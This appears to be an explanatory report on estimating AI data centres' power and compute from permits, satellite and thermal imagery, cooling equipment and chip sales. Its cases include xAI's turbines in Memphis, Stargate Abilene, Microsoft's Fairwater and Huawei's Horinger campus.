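Developers often apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. For example, Cleanview reports that Meta operated behind a company called Wildcat LLC. Projects also have code names. Data Center Frontier's *BYOP Moves to the Center of Data Center Strategy* describes Project Jade, an AI campus in Wyoming that county commissioners approved along with 2.7 GW of gas power. A search for an AI company's name, or even for "data centre", may miss an application that uses only a code name and a vague description of an industrial building.

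Local officials may know more than they can disclose, because developers commonly ask them to sign confidentiality agreements during negotiations. Residents may not learn who the customer is until after a vote. The agreements can keep the name secret for months, but they don't exempt a project from air permit requirements.

Public records laws exempt trade secrets, so companies can also ask an agency to black out parts of a permit. Business Insider received fully or partly redacted permits for 17 of Google's 53 data centres and 4 of Meta's 38. The locations of these sites may be known, but their power estimates are probably too low.

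Access also depends on the place. Virginia publishes a list of the air permits it issues, while some local governments put few documents online. What a permit file contains may also vary, because US rules are stricter in areas that do not meet air quality standards. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) maps four gas projects within five miles of such an area around Dallas and Fort Worth. Their developers avoid the stricter permitting by building outside it.

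Public records are even sparser in many other countries. At Ajman, for example, the Federation compared its images only with the company's announcements. Epoch AI says that without regulatory documents it cannot forecast a site's development as far ahead, especially before construction starts. Forecasts for American sites therefore tend to rest on better evidence than forecasts for sites abroad.

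### xAI's turbines in Memphis

The best-known conflict between permits and images is over the gas turbines at Colossus, the data centre in South Memphis that xAI (now SpaceXAI) began operating in June 2024. The nearby substation could supply only 8 MW, so xAI brought in turbines while it waited for a larger grid connection.

That summer the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, confirmed that the turbines had none. It held that temporary turbines did not need permits, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. Local groups disputed this in August 2024. The Memphis coalition's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) identified the department's apparent basis as a federal exemption for "nonroad engines", a category that typically covers machines such as construction equipment.

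Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025, on a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, showed 35 of them at the site. The health department was then considering an application for 15 permanent turbines, and it opened a public comment period in April.

The Federation's account of these events is misleading. It says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and that the 35 clearly violated this limit. But the department's position in 2024 was that the turbines needed no permit, and it approved the 15 only in July 2025. The photographs therefore showed 35 turbines without a permit, rather than 20 more than a permit allowed, and the dispute was over whether the law required one.

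In June 2025, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. Officials had said that an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days. A lawyer for the environmental law center, which represented the NAACP, said that no such exemption existed for turbines and that more than 364 days had passed anyway. xAI told Fortune (2025) that the units were "operating in compliance with all applicable laws". The utility, MLGW, said it had no authority over turbine permits and had to serve any customer in its territory, according to the Tri-State Defender.

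By then the number of turbines was falling. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, had said that xAI would remove some of the temporary ones. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that a thermal image from 1 July showed 24 on site. On 2 July the health department announced a permit for 15.

xAI welcomed the decision and promised emissions controls that would make the facility "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) objected that the department had ignored the turbines outside the permit. The two sides also described the permit differently. According to WREG, a local television station, the Chamber called the turbines secondary emergency backup, while the NAACP stressed that xAI could run them 24 hours a day. Both descriptions can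 be accurate, because one concerns the intended use and the other what the permit allows.

An analyst who relied on air permits would therefore have found no on-site turbines at Colossus for its first 13 months. After July 2025, the permit and the images matched more closely. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12 turbines, within the permit's limit of 15, though an image cannot confirm that xAI had fitted the emissions controls.

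The NAACP and other groups appealed against the permit and the department's treatment of the temporary turbines. The department had said in its replies to public comments that these were nonroad engines outside the Clean Air Act. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since contradicted that reading, writing in a passage the NAACP quotes that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources.

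The same legal question is now before a federal court in a case about another site. xAI built a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, to supply its Memphis-area data centres. Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, reports that the NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, alleging that the company had installed and run 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without air permits. In March 2026, xAI had received approval for 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW.

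xAI argued that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt. The Justice Department also tried to end the case. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the proceedings but ruled on 19 October that it could not have the suit dismissed, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and her ruling does not cover the earlier turbines in Memphis.

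As at Colossus, a camera showed equipment in Vineland, New Jersey, that the permits did not list. Journalists flew a thermal drone over DataOne's partly finished AI data centre there, and Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reported that more than 60 gas generators were powering the site without permits. The state imposed a $1.1 million fine, which Hale (2026), in *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, describes as a record. Thomas estimates that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, a 100 MW site would earn back the fine in eight to ten hours, so a developer may have little financial reason to wait for a permit.

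## How is a site's power capacity estimated, and how accurate is it?

Cooling equipment indicates a data centre's power because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Chips move no machinery and store almost no energy, so a server that draws 100 kW gives off about 100 kW of heat. According to Epoch AI, a coolant in a liquid-cooled AI data centre carries the heat out of the server racks and passes it to water, which releases it outdoors.

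Epoch AI places a site's cooling capacity between its IT power and its total facility power. The cooling equipment has to remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce, because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. But some of the site's electricity, such as the power for outdoor fans, never becomes heat inside the building. All three figures are maximums, and actual electricity use is usually lower.

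### From fans to megawatts

An air-cooled chiller removes heat by blowing air over a coil. The heat it can remove each second is the mass of air it blows in that second, multiplied by the heat capacity of air and the rise in the air's temperature. Chillers of similar design have similar fans and warm the air by similar amounts, so their capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of fans. A cooling tower sprays warm water over a porous filling while a large fan draws air through it, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. Its capacity depends on the airflow and the volume of filling, and a larger tower has room for more of both.

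Epoch AI collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. It then used regression, which finds the formula that best fits the data, to predict each product's cooling capacity from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, all of which an analyst can measure from above. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate formulas, and the one for chillers uses the number of fans. Researchers who study cities developed similar methods. For example, *Estimating cooling capacities from aerial images using convolutional neural networks* used the number of fans for air-cooled equipment and the fan diameter for towers.

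*Quantifying the cooling demand of Manhattan using aerial images*, a later urban study by Barth, Menberg and colleagues, gives its formulas in full. The researchers derived a cooling capacity of 53.3 kW per fan from 527 models of air-cooled equipment, and 130.5 kW per square metre of floor area from 634 models of cooling tower with a fan on top. The first formula implies that each of Abilene's 24-fan chillers could remove about 1.28 MW of heat.

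If a site had 100 such chillers, missing one would change the estimate by only 1%. An error in the capacity of each chiller matters much more, because sites often have long rows of identical units. If the real product is 20% more powerful than the formula predicts, every unit in the row has the same error, so counting more of them does not average it out.

Epoch AI converts cooling capacity into power with two formulas:

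IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, and it allows for the heat from other equipment. If the 100 chillers had a combined capacity of 128 MW and the overhead was 1.2, IT power would be about 107 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power would be about 149 MW.

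### Why a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4?

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence that a site's value is significantly different. According to its breakdown of power use, the 1.4 figure is the rounded average of two published ones. The Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators, reported an average of 1.44 for sites of at least 30 MW, and SemiAnalysis used 1.35 for data centres with Nvidia's AI chips. The 1.2 figure reflects the efficiency of the largest companies, such as Google, whose data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025.

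Ordinary PUE is the energy a whole site uses over a period, often a year, divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum power, and it should be slightly higher because cooling needs the most power on hot days. But the 1.4 is an average of ordinary PUE figures, with nothing explicitly added for summer.

A peak PUE of 1.4 may still be too high for modern AI sites. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents a separate dataset, cites a US energy report that put the average PUE of specialised AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, against 1.43 for all American data centres. If the right peak value for a site were 1.2 rather than 1.4, its total facility power would be 14% lower for the same IT power. When a company or utility has disclosed the total, analysts instead divide it by the peak PUE to find the IT power, so the same correction would make the IT power 17% higher.

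A single default also hides differences in equipment. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. These choices matter less for the database as a whole. Epoch AI reports that the 19.6 GW total for its 96 sites corresponds to 15.1 GW of IT power, an average ratio of 1.3.

### Google's cooling towers in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a Google building in Omaha that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

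As a check on the model, the building's permit lists 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW of heat and within 1% of the model's result. Epoch AI converts water flow to heat using an industry rule that counts every 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4.396 kW.

The match is impressive, but the rule for converting water flow to heat assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C). The heat a tower removes depends on this drop as well as on the flow. With a drop of 8 °F, the same flow would remove a fifth less heat, or about 169 MW.

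If there are chillers between the servers and the towers, the towers must also remove heat from the chillers' compressors. The 4.396 kW figure includes an allowance for this. Barth and colleagues use 3.51 kW for the same water flow, which counts only the heat that the chillers take out of the building. With that figure, the estimate from the permit would again be about 169 MW. An image may not show which figure is appropriate, because water-cooled chillers are usually indoors.

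The discrepancy is larger in the next step, which converts cooling capacity to IT power. With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would correspond to 175 to 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's site record lists only 79 MW for each of the three operating buildings. The record does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for future equipment. Some of the cooling may also serve ordinary computing, which the database is not meant to count. The agreement with the permit therefore supports the model's estimate of cooling capacity, but not the conversion of that capacity to AI power.

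### Six estimates for Abilene

Epoch AI compares the cooling estimate with other evidence where it can. The best alternative is to work from the number of chips:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by processors, memory and other parts in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for the power used by other equipment, such as the network switches between servers. Companies rarely disclose the number of chips at a site, so this method often can't be used.

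Epoch AI had six sources on power at Stargate Abilene, some of them direct reports and others its own estimates from the cooling equipment and chips. They gave between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building, a 37% difference from lowest to highest. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. This is well below the midpoint of about 165 MW, so the choice depended on judging the sources rather than averaging them.

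The site's grid connection is consistent with this choice. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes a 200 MW substation and a 1 GW substation, which together provide 1.2 GW. At 147 MW each, the eight buildings would need 1.18 GW, just within that capacity. At 190 MW each, they would need 1.52 GW, which would exceed it, although Abilene's own gas plant could supply some of the difference.

A later company statement came very close to the estimate. Dividing 147 MW by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power per building. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts", had been delivered to the customer, which is 103 MW per building. Epoch AI interprets this as IT power because it matches a figure that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported earlier. The following month, the database's projection for the whole site fell by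 about 2%, from 843 to 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

However, this was not a blind test of satellite analysis, because the researchers already had good company information from Crusoe's report before Oracle's statement. Someone with only the highest of the six estimates would have put the IT power at about 136 MW per building, nearly a third too high.

### Testing the accuracy figures

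Epoch AI gives several measures of accuracy for different questions. The most cautious comes from product specifications, which show that a unit's real cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. The same unit can remove different amounts of heat under different operating conditions. TechSpot reports that the researchers attribute the possible factor of two to fan speed.

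A cooling tower's useful capacity also depends on the weather. Evaporation can cool water only down to the wet-bulb temperature, which is higher in humid air. When the wet-bulb temperature is above the tower's target water temperature, the tower cannot reach that target (Wenzel, Fensterle and Radgen, 2023, *Catalyzing Cooling Tower Efficiency*). Two identical towers can therefore have different useful capacities in different climates, and an image will not show the difference.

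In practice, Epoch AI has not seen errors as large as a factor of two when it identified the equipment correctly. Its estimates almost exactly matched the true cooling capacity in the two cases where it obtained that figure. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that value.

The range of 77% to 118% probably makes the model look more accurate than it would be at a new site. Epoch AI says the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model adjusted to fit certain cases will usually do better on those cases than on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so a difference could come from an error in the model or in the reference value. A stronger test would be to fix the model in advance and apply it to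 sites whose capacity becomes public only later.

For readers of the database, the more useful measure is that 80% of IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This range allows for larger errors than the tuned cases showed, and it applies to IT power estimates whatever evidence they use. One estimate in five should still fall outside it, or about 19 in a database of 96 sites. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it said it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That is a fair description of Abilene, but it is too optimistic for a site where satellite images are the only evidence.

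Barth and colleagues independently tested the general approach by applying their formulas to equipment with known capacities at a research campus near Karlsruhe, Germany, and in Manhattan. They reported the errors before making any corrections.

| | Air-cooled chillers, Karlsruhe | Cooling towers, Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 36 | 596 |
| Recorded capacity | 14.9 MW | 2.3 GW |
| Error in the total | 7.7% too high | 23% too high |
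| Average deviation, weighted by capacity | 18.5% | 48% |

For air-cooled chillers above 400 kW, no estimate was more than 25% off, and the chillers at AI data centres are generally at least that large. Cooling towers were much harder to estimate. The formula tended to overestimate the capacity of towers above 16 MW, and Epoch AI puts each of the Omaha towers at about twice that. But Epoch AI's model also accounts for the fans, whereas Barth and colleagues used only a tower's floor area, so their errors do not carry over directly to Epoch AI's estimates.

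Spare equipment raises estimates in both methods. Data centres commonly install at least one more cooling unit than they need, and Barth and colleagues note that an image does not show which units are spares. If one of Omaha's seven towers were a spare, the capacity needed would be 180 MW instead of 210.5 MW. Equipment hidden under a roof lowers estimates.

Adding up many sites can reduce the relative error if the errors are independent. In Manhattan, the relative uncertainty in cooling capacity was 51% for a single building but less than 2% for the whole borough. The total for Epoch AI's 96 sites should likewise be more reliable than the figure for any one site, but it will improve much less than Manhattan's because there are far fewer sites and some assumptions affect many of them at once. For example, if a peak PUE of 1.4 is too high for AI data centres, adding more sites will not correct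 the total.

### The Fairwater misreading

The largest known error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to the rows of fans and estimated the capacity at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water.

Condensers and cooling towers can look alike from above, but a condenser fan removes far less heat. Air passing through a condenser carries heat away only by getting warmer, while air in a cooling tower also carries away the heat used to evaporate water. Across 6,575 models, Wenzel and colleagues found that the minimum airflow needed for dry cooling was a median of eight times that needed for evaporative cooling. A formula that treats condenser fans as tower fans will therefore greatly overestimate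 their capacity.

Epoch AI now estimates the building's capacity at 369 MW of IT power, or up to about 520 MW of total facility power, so the misreading was roughly three to four times too high. The site's record lists satellite images, company disclosures, regulatory filings and chip information as the basis for the new figure, but not the cooling model.

Water use can help analysts avoid this mistake, since evaporative towers need a steady supply. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* states that the Fairwater data centres' cooling techniques "use almost zero water". If so, the sites are unlikely to have rows of conventional cooling towers.

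The researchers noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was implausible. A smaller overestimate can go unnoticed for longer. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the site would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, with four buildings each using around a gigawatt. It warned that these figures were more speculative than its others. By July 2026 the projection had changed to 2.26 GW of IT power for eleven buildings in 2028. Microsoft's new layout explains some of the change, but not why the estimate for the first building fell by about half, since that building's exterior was already almost complete in September 2025. That error is well beyond a factor of 1.4.

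The current estimates may still need revision. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to have 737 MW of IT power, which would mean 880 to 1,030 MW of total facility power. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is not necessarily too low, because grid plans can include spare capacity or later buildings, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the two figures are not fully consistent.

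### Mixed cooling at Colossus 1

xAI's first Memphis data centre, now called Colossus 1, was difficult for another reason: it had cooling towers and air-cooled chillers at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, and considers this in line with the published expected capacity of 300 MW. But the top of the range is two and a half times the bottom. It would have been equally consistent with a true value of 220 or 450 MW, so the agreement is weak evidence that the method works.

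It is also unclear whether the two figures measure the same thing. The 300 MW matches the grid electricity that xAI had requested from the local utility, and that supply would have to run the cooling as well as the chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's compute, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* takes Anthropic's power figure to mean IT power, which excludes cooling, and gives its own estimate as 340 MW.

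That estimate agrees well with the number of chips. The record lists 278 MW for 200,000 H100 and H200 chips, or about 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of the other IT equipment. The 30,000 newer B200 chips add 62 MW, or about 2.1 kW each. A peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 would bring total facility power to between 410 and 480 MW. To run at that peak, the site would need its gas turbines or another source in addition to 300 MW from the grid.

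The cooling equipment also kept changing during construction. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers and was adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its IT power estimate for that period from 340 to 268 MW, then raised it back to 340 MW from November, when it expected a new substation to be supplying the building. By February 2026, all the chillers were disconnected or gone. During such a changeover, an analyst can easily count chillers that no longer run or towers that are not running yet.

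### Amazon's hidden cooling

The cooling model does not currently cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says their cooling is harder to analyse from above. Estimates for these sites must therefore use other evidence, such as backup generator capacity or the number of chips. New Carlisle, the largest site in the database by IT power, appears to use this building design.

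## How is computing capacity inferred from power?

When nobody has disclosed how many chips a site has, Epoch AI works backwards from its IT power by rearranging the formula that converts chips to power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum listed on the manufacturer's specification sheet. The server overhead is the ratio of a whole server's power to that of its AI chips alone, and the IT overhead is again 1.14. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from specification sheets. For other chips, it uses a combined overhead of 1.74, based on one Nvidia system, the GB200 NVL72. At that ratio, a 100 MW site full of 1 kW chips would hold about 57,000 of them. If Google's or Huawei's servers need more supporting equipment than Nvidia's, the formula overestimates the number of chips.

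The next step is to multiply the number of chips by the speed of each, then divide by the speed of one H100 to get H100-equivalents. Nvidia usually advertises double the normal speed, which a chip can reach only when it can skip certain zeros in the data. Epoch AI halves the advertised figure because, as far as it knows, most training of leading models does not use this shortcut.

### When the number of chips is known

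A disclosed chip count is better evidence because analysts don't have to estimate power from cooling equipment and then guess the type of chip. For example, in a document filed before offering its shares to the public, SpaceX reported that the first cluster at Colossus 2 in Memphis had "approximately 110,000 GB200 processors" and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets the 210 MW as the power of the servers. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power, and the chips amount to 278,000 H100-equivalents.

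Even a disclosed count can be ambiguous. "GB200" can mean a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 GPUs and twice the compute. Epoch AI has found that the industry usually means single GPUs, and the power figure supports that reading here. Dividing 210 MW among 110,000 GPUs gives 1.9 kW each, close to Epoch AI's figure for the same type of chip at Colossus 1, while dividing it among 220,000 gives half that.

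The filing also listed a second cluster of 110,000 chips and a further expansion of at least 220,000, which bring the site's total to 440,000 chips and 946 MW of IT power. The expansion was still a plan in the filing, so Epoch AI checked it against images from June 2026. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the researchers concluded that the expansion was in place. Half of the chips in the total are therefore counted on the basis of a company plan and indirect visual evidence.

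### Guessing the chips from sales

Without such figures, Epoch AI guesses the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips are installed one quarter after they are sold. For a Google data centre that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations. For a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

The sales figures are estimates too. Epoch AI uses executives' comments to split Nvidia's AI hardware revenue between chip generations, then divides each generation's revenue by the estimated average price of its chips. Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell.

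To divide those totals among buyers, Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue at about 21% in 2024, and adjusts them using companies' investment figures. This shows roughly what a company bought, but not which building the chips went to. An owner might put its newest chips in one site and move older ones to another.

Epoch AI's datasets on chip ownership and data centres also overlap. Its estimate of xAI's chips comes from its analysis of xAI's sites, and its estimate for Amazon draws partly on its analysis of Amazon's sites. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the independent parts of the ownership data, but agreement between the two datasets on xAI would not be independent confirmation.

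The evidence on Huawei's Ascend chips is weaker. Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates to get about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and 200,000 older 910Bs for 2025. The Wire China puts 800,000 910Cs at the high end of several estimates for that year. By contrast, Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that a US official told Congress Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips of any kind in 2025. The official may have meant only chips made entirely in China. According to Epoch AI, many 910Cs contained processor parts from TSMC in Taiwan, and Huawei had stockpiled foreign components.

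### Huawei's Horinger campus

Cottier and Bye had to rely on these sales estimates in their November 2026 study of Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The campus has West, South and North zones, all with nearly identical three-storey buildings, so an estimate based on floor area would have treated the zones alike.

In an image from 18 August 2026, two buildings in the South zone had many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. Of two buildings in the North zone, one had three towers and a few small chillers, and the other had no visible cooling equipment. The equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North zone was probably not just waiting for more to be installed. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as the industry average in the same space, and Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips.

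That left two buildings in the South zone and two in the West zone. Using the cooling model, the researchers estimated their combined IT power at 286 MW. According to Huawei's documents, the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large models. But the campus probably has other uses, so the study describes 286 MW as the most that could be available for AI. From the images, the researchers judged that three of the four buildings were operating and expected the fourth to start by December.

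Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips would fill the racks, this time assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the first building to open received mostly 910Cs with some 910Bs, and the others only 910Cs. This gave about 113,000 chips across the three operating buildings, of which about 105,000 were 910Cs and 8,000 were 910Bs. Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures. The estimated total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

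As a check, the study compared this with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest AI sites in China. The check is fairly weak, because half or twice as many chips would also have looked plausible. It also relies on the disputed sales figures. If Huawei had made only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, Horinger's 910Cs would equal more than half of that year's output.

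### Why the directory lists 170 MW

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's entry in the database, lists only 170 MW of IT power for the same 81,000 H100-equivalents. The entry assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which reduces the 286 MW for all four buildings to 216 MW. It also leaves out the building that was not yet operating, which reduces the total to 170 MW. The 76% is unrelated to the 910C's rating of 0.76 H100-equivalents.

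| Building | Zone | Operating from | IT power after adjustment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 | South | May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | South | August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | West | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW | 23,000 |

The 76% is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, a development zone that includes other companies' data centres, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack in the three operating buildings were in use, they would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100-equivalents.

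Dividing 170 MW by 113,000 chips gives 1.5 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. Dividing that by the combined overhead of 1.74 gives about 0.86 kW, which is what the chip itself would use. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* gives about 23 MW for 16,000 Ascend chips, or 1.4 kW each. The 1.5 kW and 1.4 kW figures may not include exactly the same equipment, but they suggest that the formula's result for power per chip is reasonable.

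### Comparing compute per 100 MW

Horinger and Colossus 2 show how much compute can differ for the same amount of power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, the day Horinger's entry was updated. The table adds two sites, using records from June and October 2026.

| Site | Chips | Evidence for chip type | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per 100 MW |
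|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | Company filing | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 118,000 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | Company statements | 340 MW | 276,000 | 81,000 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei 910C | Inferred | 221 MW | 123,000 | 56,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei 910C and 910B | Inferred | 170 MW | 81,000 | 48,000 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, so power alone would overstate Horinger's compute relative to Colossus 2 by a factor of about 2.5. The 286 MW figure for Horinger is not comparable with its 81,000 H100-equivalents, because only the power figure includes empty racks and a building that was not running. Using it would make the difference look fourfold.

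The gap comes from differences between the chips. A chip at Colossus 2 uses about 2.15 kW, counting its share of other IT equipment, and provides about as much compute as 2.5 H100s. A chip at Horinger uses 70% as much power but provides less than a third of the compute.

This comparison does not depend on the accuracy of the cooling model. If Horinger's power were 20% higher, the formula would also give it 20% more chips, so its compute per 100 MW would stay the same. The result depends on the type of chip and the power each one needs, and it can vary even between sites with the same chip. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers another site in Inner Mongolia, whose chips may belong to the Chinese technology company ByteDance. Epoch AI infers that this site also uses the 910C, but gives it 17% more compute per 100 MW than Horinger. Horinger's few older chips explain only a little of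 this difference, and most of it probably comes from different assumptions about power per chip.

Newer chips do not always give a site more compute per 100 MW. Epoch AI expects Horinger's next building, due in early 2028, to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT. It expects the building to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 27,000 per 100 MW, which is well below the campus's current figure. Huawei used smaller processor dies in the 950 than in the 910C, probably because Chinese factories can make them with fewer defects.

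### How the errors combine

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so their errors multiply too. Suppose the estimates of a site's power and its compute per megawatt are each within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If both are too high by that factor, the compute estimate is almost twice the true value. If the errors are independent, they often partly cancel, and the compute estimate should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value 80% of the time.

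Assuming the wrong chip can distort a compute estimate more than a typical error in power. At Colossus 1, the older H100s and H200s provide about 72,000 H100-equivalents per 100 MW, while the B200s provide about 123,000. If an analyst assumed B200s at a site that had H100s, the compute estimate would be about 1.7 times the true figure, even if the power estimate was perfect.

An error in the installation date can lead to that mistake. Blackwell chips made up about a third of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70% of its computing revenue in the next one. Moving a building's opening date by three months in mid-2025 would therefore change which chip generation an analyst expected to find inside, as well as the date on which that compute appeared in the database. The effect is smaller when a company's sales mix is stable, or when it has disclosed its chips.

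The date also affects the estimate for Horinger. Building 5 started operating by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye assume that it has only 910Cs. But Huawei was mass-producing a newer chip, the 950PR, by the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's roadmap study projects that it will make 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs that year. Some 950PRs could have reached Building 5 even with a four-month delay. If the building's chips provided only as much compute per megawatt as Epoch AI expects from the 950DT, the campus would have about 64,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

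That is well within the study's interval of 36,000 to 141,000, which is wider than the usual error in power would explain. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.4 at 80% confidence becomes about 1.54 at 90%, which would give a range of 53,000 to 125,000. The remaining uncertainty presumably comes from other assumptions, such as which types of chip are installed and how full the racks are.

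Whether this wide a range matters depends on the question. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only 13% of Colossus 2's compute, so Colossus 2 is clearly larger. Horinger could also pass a training compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at either end of the range. Reaching it would take between 4 and 16 days at theoretical peak speed, and a real run at a fraction of that speed could still finish within months. But the range is too wide to rank Horinger against other large Chinese sites, such as VNET Bayin Ulanqab, whose estimated capacity of 123,000 H100-equivalents falls inside it.

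### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

H100-equivalents compare only chips' peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI chose this format because, as far as it knows, developers mostly use 8-bit numbers to train leading models. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its 910C, so the sales model assumes it is about twice the 16-bit speed. Companies often use 4-bit numbers to run finished models, and the gap between two chips can be different in that format. Nvidia's B300 is about 5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 on 8-bit numbers, but nearly 7 times as fast on 4-bit numbers.

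The measure also ignores memory. To produce each word of an answer, a chip must read much of the model from its memory, so memory speed can matter more than calculation speed. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* considers H100-equivalents a better guide to training than to inference. It notes that Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to meet US export rules for China, scores far below an H100 but is arguably better at inference. Similarly, the Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, compared with 0.76 for the 910C, but it has more memory than the 910C and can read it about 25% faster.

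A total in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking. During training, chips sit idle while they wait for results from one another, but the total is the same whether they share a fast network or stand in separate buildings with slow links. Huawei makes up for some of the weakness of its chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system of 384 910Cs that can all communicate directly, whereas Nvidia's comparable system has 72 GPUs. Each 910C has only a third of the performance of a Blackwell chip, but the whole system has almost twice the computing speed of Nvidia's. H100-equivalents count the extra chips but not the benefit of connecting them closely.

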